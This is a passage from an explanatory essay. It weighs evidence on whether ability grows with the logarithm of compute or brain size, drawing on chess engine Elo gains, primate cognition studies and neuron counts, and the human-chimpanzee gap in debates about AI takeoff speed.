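| Neumann and Gros | Training compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 66 |
| Braun | Search, 100 to 1,000 positions | 469 | 141 |
| Braun | Search, 10,000 to 100,000 positions | 137 | 41 |
| *Useful data* | Thinking time, 10-second games | 435 | 131 |
| *Useful data* | Thinking time, 60-second games | 241 | 73 |

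In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Blass estimates that doubling the speed once added about 70 Elo points but now adds almost nothing for the best engines.

Draws explain part of this decline. In the 60-second test, the side with eight times as much time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. The draws pull its average score towards one half, so its lead was only 218 points. Among the decisive games, it won about 112 for every one it lost, which corresponds to a lead of about 820 points. This argument appeared years ago in another TalkChess thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, where one contributor found that the gain per doubling falls much less when draws are excluded.

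Crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can return captured pieces to the board, has few draws. In *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019), doubling the search led to 80 wins in 100 games with no draws, a gain of 241 points. With so few games, the margin of error is 89 points either way, but even the low end is twice the usual gain in chess.

### From club player to champion to engine

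We can now count the doublings between an ordinary player and the best person, and between the best person and the best machine. An average club player is rated about 1,500, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in May 2014, the highest rating Thompson and colleagues found for any person. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, at 3,665 in its slowest games.

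At 73 points per doubling:

- **Club player to Carlsen:** 1,382 points, or 19 doublings (about 500,000 times more compute).
- **Carlsen to Stockfish 18:** 783 points, or nearly 11 doublings (about 1,700 times more compute).

Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is more than half of Carlsen's lead over a club player, and almost as large as his 882-point lead over someone rated 2,000, roughly where national-level players begin. By the rating formula, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in 90 games against Stockfish.

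Machines pulled far ahead of the human champion even though returns to compute were logarithmic and fairly modest. Multiplying compute by 3.6, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain weight, adds about 135 rating points at the historical rate, enough for an expected score of 0.69 against an opponent rated equal before the increase. The gap with the champion grew large because compute increased so much and the software kept improving. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17, from 2024, to play equally well in short games, and about 16 times as long in longer ones.

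If each doubling added 41 points, as in Braun's last step, getting from Carlsen to Stockfish 18 would take 19 doublings rather than 11.

Chess programs took decades to get from the level of an ordinary player to that of the world champion, whereas Yudkowsky argues that a machine would cross the human range almost at once. Early versions of MacHack had a rating of about 1,500 in the mid-1960s, and a machine first beat the champion some thirty years later, after rapid growth in compute. Ratings then kept rising at nearly the same pace, to about 3,200 in 2011. But players differ in years of study as well as in talent, so the range of chess skill may be much wider than the range of general mental ability.

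### How reliable is the gap?

The 783-point figure is less certain than it looks. Thompson and colleagues could use matches between programs and people only up to 2006, and after that they relied on tournaments between programs. Elo ratings measure only relative strength, so these tournaments cannot show how far programs as a group are above people. Games between programs and people can, but they provide very little information when the human champion loses almost every one. The Elo system also assumes that A's advantage over C follows from A's advantage over B and B's over C, which need not hold between opponents that play in very different ways.

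The estimated lead also depends on the time allowed per game. In the Computer Chess Index's fastest games, Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3,553, which would cut its lead over Carlsen to 671 points. Even if the engine scale were 200 points too high, Carlsen would score only about 3 points in 100 games against the 3,665-rated Stockfish. The machines are clearly ahead, but we can't say whether their lead is 600 points or 900.

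The gap in Go looks larger than in chess but is harder to check. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, at 5,135 and the top human player, Shin Jinseo, at 3,800. If both ratings are on the same scale, Shin would win about one game in 2,200. They may not be, because Thompson and colleagues worked out most programs' ratings from the ranks of their opponents and the size of handicaps. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search during play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) rates its network without search at 3,055, well below the best professionals.

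*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that competed against people in the public rankings of Generals.io, an online strategy game, where 14,616 players completed 173,776 games. It led the next best player by between 137 and 156 points, depending on how quickly the ratings adjusted to new results. Its expected score against that player was about 0.7, and under one setting there was up to a 25 per cent chance that another player was rated at least as high. This agent has only just passed the best people, whereas chess engines have had decades to extend their lead.

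### What games have that other work lacks

Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily generate its own training data. Braun's program played 3.25 million games in two and a half days, and a computer could score each one immediately. A machine learning medicine or diplomacy has to wait for results, and people may disagree about whether they were good. The gain from each doubling of compute could be much smaller where feedback is slow or unclear.

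More compute also helps a program only with the goal it is pursuing. Some versions of the chess engine Leela play without a queen to give opponents a head start. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that one such version won 35 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent when it searched 800 positions per move, but 25 per cent when it searched more. Ordinary search assumes the opponent will reply well, which is probably a poor way to recover from a lost position against someone who makes mistakes. A different search method raised the win rate at 800 positions to 58 per cent.

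Much useful work isn't a contest, so a small improvement doesn't turn into a near-certain victory. Thompson and colleagues also studied US weather forecasts, where ten times more computing power reduced the error in three-day temperature predictions by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. This progress is also logarithmic, so a hundredfold increase reduces the error by only two-thirds of a degree.

Even among games, the room for skill varies. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) collects estimates of how many levels of skill each game has, where players at one level regularly beat those at the level below. Go has about 40 levels, chess 16, checkers 8 and backgammon 4, while poker has only 1 or 2. A machine can be far better than people at Go, but in poker luck hides much of the difference between a good player and an excellent one. Nobody has a comparable count for scientific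 research or running a company, so we don't know how much room they leave above the best people.

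## How does mental ability change with brain size across primates?

Comparative psychologists give many species the same problem and check whether scores rise with brain size, since animals can't play the matches needed for an Elo rating. Primates suit this method well. Most rely on sight and have good hands, so one apparatus works for nearly all of them. Their brains also range from about 2 grams in a mouse lemur to about 500 in a gorilla, a 250-fold difference that should be wide enough to show whether ability grows with the logarithm of brain size.

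### Many species, many problems

An animal can fail a test for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. When experimenters in 1968 tested whether several kinds of monkey could work food off a bent wire, most of the squirrel monkeys never tried. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) addressed this by checking whether the same kinds of animal do well on many unrelated problems. A species may find one apparatus dull or awkward, but is unlikely to find them all so.

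A review of the literature up to 2001 covers nine kinds of problem on which primates differed. In one, the animal must work out which of several crossed strings leads to food. In others, it must drop a learned habit or remember where an experimenter hid a reward. The studies used 30 procedures and covered 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). In one procedure, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to free food from wires bent into 40 different patterns, and the chimpanzees did better on every type of pattern.

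Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera on each procedure, then fitted a statistical model in which a genus could be good at everything, good at particular kinds of problem, or both. No genus was especially good at one kind of problem, but genera did differ in overall performance, and the great apes did significantly better than the other lineages. In 229 comparisons between pairs of genera, the ranking was consistent 85 per cent of the time.

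In people, psychologists call this sort of result the general factor of intelligence, meaning that someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) reports a similar tendency among individual cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, and adds that the factor separating one primate species from another correlates with brain volume. But a ranking gives only the order of the genera, so we need scores to learn how much ability a larger brain adds.

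Comparisons of this kind are all complicated by the fact that primate species are related. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well on tests, but they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. In that case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. In *Primate encephalization*, Lefebvre (2012) reviews 26 comparative studies and notes that many early studies ignored this problem. Researchers now include a family tree in their statistical models. These models assume that close relatives will have similar scores, and brain size counts as a predictor only to the extent that it and ability have changed together on separate branches.

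### Total size or size for the body

Larger animals have larger brains, and researchers long assumed that much of the additional tissue was there to run the larger body. The encephalization quotient (EQ), which the neuroscientist Harry Jerison set out in 1973, removes that part by dividing an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for a mammal of its size. With both weights in grams,

$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{brain weight}}{0.12 \times (\text{body weight})^{0.667}}.$$

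A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of about 195 grams and an actual brain mass of about 1,400 grams, giving an EQ of 7. A 2.5-kilogram capuchin monkey with a 70-gram brain has an EQ of about 3. A 90-kilogram gorilla with a 480-gram brain has an EQ of only 2, although gorillas do better than capuchins on mental tests. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites the gorilla and capuchin as a case that EQ cannot explain.

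In 2007 Deaner, van Schaik and two colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted the overall ability scores from the earlier analysis. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, total brain size and the size of the neocortex, the main part of the cortex in mammals, both predicted ability well. Measures that corrected for body size did not. The neocortex did no better than the whole brain, although many researchers had expected it to because they thought of it as the thinking part. Deaner warned against taking the result too literally, since some brain tissue must serve the body, and elephants and whales have larger brains than we do.

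*A farewell to EQ* (2021) estimates how much brain tissue a body needs by looking at species whose males are much larger than their females. The two sexes share a body plan and, presumably, much the same intelligence, so the difference between their brains shows what a larger body requires. By this estimate, brain weight needs to rise only as body weight to the power 0.27. An animal with twice the body weight would therefore need 21 per cent more brain, compared with 59 per cent under Jerison's exponent. Using the version of the formula quoted in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024), a 50-kilogram chimpanzee needs just over 1 gram of brain for its body, compared with about 160 grams under Jerison's formula. Subtracting a gram makes almost no difference, and brain size corrected this way correlates with total brain size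 at above 0.98.

EQ may also fail because of measurement error. Body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the differences in brain size between primates, according to *Whatever you want* (2019). EQ depends on the small remainder, where errors in weighing bodies and brains matter a great deal. The close link with body size also weakens the case for total brain size, because its effects are hard to separate from those of other traits that come with a large body, such as a long life.

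A wider survey favours absolute size but also supports one relative measure. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) pools 44 analyses and finds that mental ability correlates with brain volume, neocortex size and the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain).

### What a tripling adds

The best data for measuring the size of the effect come from ManyPrimates, a group of laboratories that test their animals in the same way and pool the results. *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research* (2019) describes the pilot study, which covered 12 species at 11 sites. The full study covered 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups and let the animal choose immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. Guessing succeeds a third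 of the time.

ManyPrimates compared the scores with 11 features of each species' life in the wild, including diet, group size and home range, and found no link with any of them. Van Schaik and colleagues then regressed each species' average score on the natural logarithm of its brain weight, repeating the analysis on 100 possible family trees. Brain weight predicted the score, but EQ did not.

The link between mental ability and brain size was weak in the full sample, and it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for two tests. But many species were represented by only one or two animals, and individuals vary a lot. The fit improved each time van Schaik and colleagues dropped the species with the fewest animals.

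| Species included | Number of species | Gain from tripling brain weight | Gain per tenfold | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41 | 12 points (2 to 16) | 26 points | about 10% |
| At least 7 animals each | 19 | 14 points (7 to 20) | 29 points | about 50% |
| At least 10 animals each | 11 | 13 points (8 to 16) | 26 points | about 80% |

The points are percentage points of correct choices, converted from the published slopes, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The last column is a rough conversion from those slopes and their uncertainty, treating each analysis as an ordinary regression on one variable. Van Schaik and colleagues call the fit at ten animals per species near-perfect, and even 80 per cent would be a lot of variation in animal behaviour for brain size alone to explain. Some of the improvement in fit surely comes from less noise. But 11 species is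 few, and the species that zoos and laboratories keep in large numbers aren't a random sample of primates.

The gain hardly changes from row to row, so it is more reliable than the share of variation explained. A rhesus macaque's brain weighs about 90 grams and a chimpanzee's about 390. The 11-species line predicts that the macaque will get 65 per cent correct and the chimpanzee 82 per cent, so a brain 4.3 times heavier goes with about half as many errors.

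This is the same logarithmic pattern as in language models and chess programs, with a *b* of about 26 points per tenfold increase in brain size. The fit is weaker evidence for a logarithmic relationship than it looks, because researchers in this field routinely put brain size on a logarithmic axis before fitting a line. They do this partly for convenience, since a few great apes would determine the slope on an ordinary axis. The scores also vary too much to distinguish a logarithm from a shallow power law.

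The line also fails at both ends. It predicts a score worse than guessing for a brain under about 6 grams and a perfect score for one of about 1,900 grams. For a human brain it predicts 96 per cent. The predicted score for a chimpanzee is only 18 points below perfect, so a test like this cannot measure much of what a brain larger than an ape's might add.

### Self-control

The largest comparison outside memory is a 2014 study of self-control by MacLean and colleagues. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes how the team gave 567 animals from 36 species two tasks. In the first, called A-not-B, an animal learned that food was always in one place, watched an experimenter move it, and then had to search in the new place. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to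 go to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of a species' social groups predicted little.

Researchers dispute whether this holds beyond monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) re-examines the A-not-B results and finds that only monkeys and apes beat chance. It also cites MacLean and colleagues for a link between brain size and scores in that group alone, with a p-value of 0.71 for other mammals. But that p-value matches the one for the A-not-B task. On the cylinder task and the combined score, MacLean and colleagues found a significant link among non-primates too. The test against chance was weak for some groups because it covered only three species of bird and six of lemurs and their relatives.

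### Counting neurons

Brain weight is an indirect measure of whatever produces thought, and nerve cells (neurons) are the obvious candidate. The Brazilian neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent devised a quick way to count them, called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes the method. Researchers break up a piece of preserved brain in a detergent solution that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, suspended in a known volume of liquid. Each cell has one nucleus, so researchers can count the nuclei in a small sample and scale up to the whole piece. A stain that marks neurons separates them from other cells. The method gives results similar to stereology, the slower technique of counting cells in thin slices under a microscope.

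These counts showed that the number of neurons in a gram of brain varies between animals. Lefebvre reports that in primates the number of neurons rises in proportion to brain weight, because cell density stays much the same. In most other mammals neurons get larger as the brain grows, so each gram holds fewer. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, a study of the mammal group that includes elephants, concludes that brain volume is a misleading measure of cell number when comparing animals from different orders.

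Counts and estimates by Herculano-Houzel, her collaborators and others give these approximate figures:

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 90 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 390 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7.4 billion |
| Gorilla | 500 g | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Human | 1,400 g | 86 billion | 16 billion (about 20 billion by stereology) |
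| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

The whole-brain figures for the chimpanzee and the gorilla are estimates based on the primate rules and on counts of parts of the brain. For the birds, the last column gives the pallium, which corresponds to the cortex.

A chimpanzee has 3.5 to 4.4 times as many cortical neurons as a macaque, and its brain is heavier by about the same factor. It therefore makes little difference whether we measure primate brains by weight or by neurons, and a tripling of either goes with the same gain of 12 to 14 points on the memory test. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and that it differs from other primate brains in having more neurons.

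The elephant is also no longer an exception if we count only neurons in the cortex. Its brain has three times as many neurons as ours, but about 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and its cortex has fewer than a chimpanzee's. Whales also appear to have few cortical neurons for the size of their brains, though the numbers are more contested. A minke whale's cortex has about twice the mass of a human one. An earlier stereological study estimated that it held 12.8 billion neurons, close to the human count. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) used the isotropic fractionator and found 3.2 billion, a tenth as many per gram as in people. The lower count fits *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014), which describes the cortex of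 the whale's hoofed relatives as highly folded but poor in neurons.

The argument from elephants and whales assumes that they are less intelligent than humans, but nobody has given whales the test batteries used on monkeys and apes. The number of cortical neurons looks like a better measure than brain size mainly because it ranks these animals below us, where most people already placed them.

Birds offer a stricter test because experimenters can give them the same tasks as apes. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that all three species did as well as great apes on the cylinder task. A raven's brain weighs about one twenty-eighth as much as a chimpanzee's. The gap in cortical neurons is smaller, at five- or sixfold, but the raven still has fewer than a macaque, so neuron counts don't explain how it matches an ape. *Bird brains*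 (Chappell, 2016), a comment on the study, points out that brain size did predict scores among the birds. The slope may hold within a group of similarly built animals while the starting point differs between groups, as it did for the chess and Go programs.

### Where scores do not follow size

Some evidence from monkeys goes against the pattern. The Primate Cognition Test Battery, published in 2007 to compare apes with young children, includes physical problems (space, quantities, tools) and social ones (following a gaze, learning from others). Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 long-tailed macaques and olive baboons. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the apes. Chimpanzees did better than macaques at spatial problems and tool use, but not at any of the social tasks.

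Lemurs have even smaller brains. *The lemur baseline* reports that three lemur species did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical part of the same battery but equally well on the social part. The three species scored about the same, although a ring-tailed lemur's brain weighs roughly ten times as much as a mouse lemur's. The ManyPrimates slope predicts a gap of about 26 points for a tenfold difference in brain weight. A small battery with few animals per species could miss a gap of several points, but it is unlikely to miss one that large. It seems more likely that the social tasks do not depend much on brain size, or that an animal can pass them in a simple way.

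Behaviour in the wild does not fit a smooth curve any better. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases of primate tool use, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013), and the skew remains after allowing for how much researchers have studied each species. The list includes capuchins, whose brains are somewhat smaller than a macaque's, but not gorillas, whose brains are the largest of any primate except humans. Tool use may depend on what an animal needs to get at its food, in which case it is a poor measure of general ability.

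The size of one part of the brain may also matter more than total brain size. In one comparison of primates' scores on tests of mental control, the best single predictor was the size of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, although the best model also included total brain size. In the ManyPrimates data, Van Schaik and colleagues found that the size of the neocortex predicted scores about as well as the size of the whole brain did. The cerebellum did slightly better in the full sample, but not in the 11 well-tested species. Data on the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, and on the main visual area covered too few species for a formal test.

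Others doubt that the tests measure intelligence at all. Parrots, like great apes and the crow family, will wait a long time for a larger reward, which few other animals do, so they should be good at self-control. Yet they seem to do poorly on the cylinder task, which prompted *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a songbird with a tiny brain does well on the same task. If animals that seem similarly capable in other ways score so differently, part of the task's link with brain size may come from how animals see the cylinder or how hungry they are.

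The memory test has a comparable flaw, which van Schaik and colleagues found in their own results. Larger-brained species were already ahead when they could choose at once, and every group lost accuracy at about the same rate as the delay grew. If larger brains helped animals remember, the lead should have grown with the delay. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that the lead came from attention instead. They cite an experiment in which two species of South American monkey did much better when the food was in one of nine boxes than when it was in one of two. With only two boxes, a monkey that guesses still finds the food half the time, and the monkeys apparently didn't bother to watch closely.

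## Does the step from apes to humans show large returns to brain size?

Memory tests with cups are too easy for people, so to judge what the larger human brain adds, writers point instead to the vast difference between what chimpanzees and people have achieved. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same layout, and the two lineages separated only about six million years ago, a few hundred thousand generations. The argument for large returns to brain size is that if so little else changed, the extra brain tissue seems to explain most of the difference in achievement.

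### Two versions of the argument

Carl Shulman, an adviser to the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, emphasised brain size in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He cited Herculano-Houzel, whose neuron counts led her to describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. Humans grow a larger brain and then train it through an unusually long childhood, much as an AI developer builds a larger model and trains it for longer. AI models have kept improving with size and training, and have repeatedly gained abilities that sceptics thought were out of reach. Shulman therefore sees the evidence from human evolution and from AI scaling as supporting each other.

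He also explains why other animals did not take the same route. Suppose a small mammal has an even chance of dying in any three months. Only one in 1,024 would survive a childhood of 30 months, so nearly all the resources used to grow large brains would be wasted. Our ancestors were large and long-lived, and they could learn from others in their group. Once language and tools made learning more useful, the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its drawbacks, and the food it helped them find could support an even larger one.

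Yudkowsky gives brain size a much smaller role in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Australopithecus, an ape-like ancestor of humans, had a brain little larger than a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky argues that if enlarging that brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, the change would have taken far less time, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. He attributes most of the gap between Australopithecus and humans to better "algorithms", meaning the ways the brain processes information.

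He uses brain size only to set an upper limit on hardware. Brains grew about fourfold, not a hundredfold, over the five million years of evolution from Australopithecus to *Homo sapiens*. He thinks this counts against models in which steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially growing hardware. But it only counts against a small gain per tenfold increase in hardware, because a fourfold increase would also produce a large gain under a logarithmic law if the gain per tenfold were large enough.

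Yudkowsky also sees no sign that intelligence became harder to improve. By his count, 3.2 million years passed between Australopithecus and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second interval should be much longer than the first. He admits that nobody can say how much cognitive improvement each interval contains, and that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which could hide rising difficulty. But he thinks difficulty is unlikely to have risen much, because a mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread through a population and is half as likely to spread at all. Evolution would therefore have stalled if the benefits had shrunk much.

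He adds that if returns diminished sharply, other species should have caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the others, whereas only one species has language and technology. The fossil record weakens this point, because several large-brained human species were alive 100,000 years ago, including the Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours. Our species may be the only one with language and technology today because its closest competitors died out.

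### Why did the brain grow at all?

Yudkowsky's strongest argument concerns how animals divide their energy. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the human body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that leaves more energy for muscle or the immune system. But hominid brains grew. Yudkowsky compares this with the Jevons paradox in economics, where more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light. He concludes that improvements in the brain's algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

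A simple model shows how much this tells us about logarithmic returns. Let *S* be brain size, *e* the efficiency of its wiring, *v* the value of intelligence for survival and reproduction, and *c* the cost of each gram. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of effective size, then

$$\text{net benefit} = v \ln(eS) - cS.$$

The benefit is greatest when *S* = *v*/*c*. With logarithmic returns, better wiring adds the same amount of benefit to a small brain as to a large one, so it doesn't change the best brain size. If better wiring was the only other change, a fourfold growth in the brain would mean that returns were better than logarithmic.

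But *v* and *c* could change too. Language and toolmaking made intelligence more valuable, and cooking made it easier to feed a large brain. If *v* doubled and *c* halved, the best brain size would quadruple even though returns were logarithmic throughout. Brain growth therefore shows that *v* rose relative to *c*, but not what shape the returns had. Yudkowsky makes a related distinction in his summary of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describing brain growth as evidence about returns in reproductive fitness, not as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size.

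### How much of the gap belongs to culture?

An engineer has a larger brain than a chimpanzee, but she has also learned from thousands of generations of other people. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are special mainly because they are so good at learning from one another. On this view, most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from knowledge our species has accumulated, and a single human brain would be much less capable without it.

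In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested the idea on children too young for school. For the study, they designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which has ten physical tasks and six social ones. Other researchers later gave the battery to monkeys and lemurs.

| Group | Number tested | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
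|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | about 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 32 | about 59% | about 35% |

At two and a half, a child's brain already weighs around three times as much as a chimpanzee's, yet the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. If a larger brain improved every mental skill, they should have been ahead on these as well as the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved a specific set of social skills for taking part in a culture, rather than simply more general intelligence.

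The difference in age weakens the evidence from the equal scores on physical tasks. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), so they had had four times as long as the children to learn about the physical world. The children were also far from their adult ability, while a ten-year-old chimpanzee is close to its own.

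The lemurs' scores also suggest that the battery is insensitive to brain size. In *The lemur baseline*, mouse lemurs, whose brains are less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's, found the food in 67 per cent of the spatial memory trials, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Tests on which animals with such different brain sizes do reasonably well can easily fail to show the benefit of a threefold increase.

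The social tasks also favoured the children, because the experimenter was human. Even so, the social gap was very large, and skill at copying others seems rare. None of the 51 lemurs who tried the social learning task used the method they were shown. Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four parrot species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020). Testing human adults for comparison would be pointless, because the tasks are too easy for them.

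The reverse experiment, raising an ape among people, has had mixed results. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues raised a bonobo named Kanzi with constant exposure to English and a keyboard of symbols. At eight years old, he carried out about as many unfamiliar spoken requests as a two-year-old girl. The girl later spoke in full sentences, but Kanzi never did. Human company can therefore improve an ape's performance a good deal, but it does not give the ape a human mind.

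### Invention and forgetting

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that even clever adults are nearly helpless without knowledge passed down from others. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died of malnutrition beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well, partly because the explorers had not learned how to prepare a local fern safely. Henrich thinks genes and culture drove each other's evolution. As useful knowledge accumulated, people who were better at learning it left more children, and their larger brains let more knowledge accumulate.

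In his interview with Patel, Shulman says that every population invents some skills and loses others, for instance when the few people who know a technique die. Tasmania's small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. Chimpanzees may discover a way of getting at food and copy it from one another, but they rarely teach, and their technology has stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years. Our ancestors began to gain skills faster than they lost them, and the additional skills let them feed more people, who invented more.

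Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, uses the same history. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they learn. Pope attributes the jump from apes to humans to this ability, which no other species had to any great extent.

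If that is right, the ape-to-human step is a poor guide to what a larger machine would gain. Language models train on the written record from the start, and developers can copy a trained model without losing anything it has learned. These systems therefore already have the gain our ancestors made by starting to accumulate knowledge.

### Could a small increase have crossed a threshold?

Yet a species may need a fairly capable brain before it can accumulate culture. If a learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill lasts about ten handovers on average. At 95 per cent it lasts about 20, and at 99 per cent about 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make each skill last much longer, and a population that had been losing knowledge could start to gain it. Brain size would then have had a large effect through culture, even if the improvement in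 any single mind was small.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an imaginary brain interface that transfers skills directly from one chimpanzee to another. He expects that even after a million years such chimpanzees would not understand linear algebra. He argues that better communication and better brains depended on each other, so nobody can neatly divide the credit between them.

He also takes seriously the reply that these were one-off gains. If accumulating knowledge is a threshold and we have crossed it, larger brains or better algorithms might not bring another jump of the same size. Yudkowsky answers that we may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold, since people still communicate slowly through speech. Thousands of copies of Einstein who could share thoughts perfectly would be much further past it.

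As he points out himself, that answer is weaker if the first 1 per cent of the ability to pass on knowledge brings most of the benefit. A thousand people who can pass on a little of what they know might beat a hundred million who can pass on nothing, while a thousand perfect communicators might still lose to a hundred million ordinary ones. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the printing press, which came long after speech and writing but seems to have brought larger gains than either.

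Yudkowsky finds a threshold of general understanding less convincing. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so nothing smarter is worth building. Yudkowsky replies that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. They could in principle follow written rules that simulate the mind of a great mathematician, but they would not understand the subject. If there is a level at which a mind can quickly grasp any solvable problem, people are below it.

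A small increase in brain size could have had enormous consequences if it took our ancestors past a threshold. A similar increase from the modern human level would have equally large consequences only if it crossed another threshold, so we can't infer the size of future gains from the threshold argument alone.

### Were chimpanzees ever selected for this?

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) questions whether the chimpanzee is a fair starting point. He argues that AI will probably transform the economy gradually, so he has to explain why human evolution looks so abrupt. He says natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were good at science, technology or passing on knowledge. Selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge because it mostly helps the group. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at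 all three.

The wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument* credits Richard Ngo with naming the argument in 2020. The argument implies that a chimpanzee can do much less than a 390-gram brain could if selection had favoured technical ability for a few million years. Part of the apparent return to a larger brain would then come from a change in what natural selection favoured. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so Christiano expects AI progress to be smoother.

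Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online. Yudkowsky agreed that neither species was selected to be useful in this sense, but he attributed the chimpanzees' uselessness to a lack of general ability. He pointed out that our ancestors were selected for making hand axes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear power plants, yet the same brains could master physics, chemistry and metallurgy. A change to few genes had opened up many kinds of work at once. He concluded that there are places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side."

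That is good evidence that small changes in design can bring large gains, but much weaker evidence about size. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the change was something other than a larger brain.

### What else changed besides size?

Genetic research supports both sides. People have several genes that chimpanzees lack, including one that mainly affects brain size and one that mainly affects wiring. The first, ARHGAP11B, increases the number of cells that go on to produce neurons. When researchers added it to marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. The second, SRGAP2C, slows the maturing of connections between neurons and lets each neuron have more of them, at least in mice.

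The large-scale wiring also differs. In people, a bundle of fibres that connects the brain's language areas extends much further into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, than it does in chimpanzees. Human brains also develop more slowly. At birth they are less than a third of their adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees, and connections in the front of the cortex keep maturing into a person's twenties. Children therefore do much of their brain growth around people who talk to them and teach them.

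Any of these traits might have caused the human advantage or resulted from it. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that our genes have been evolving for about ten thousand generations in a world shaped by culture. Children's unusual ability to absorb knowledge might have started the process, or it might have evolved because there was already so much to learn.

Extinct relatives offer a way to separate brain size from the other changes. The volumes below are rounded, and many come from only a few skulls. The chimpanzee figure is the one in *The lemur baseline*.

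| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Relative to a chimpanzee | When it lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 370 | 1 | today |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 450 | 1.2 | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago |
| *Homo erectus* | 950 | 2.6 | from about 2 million years ago |
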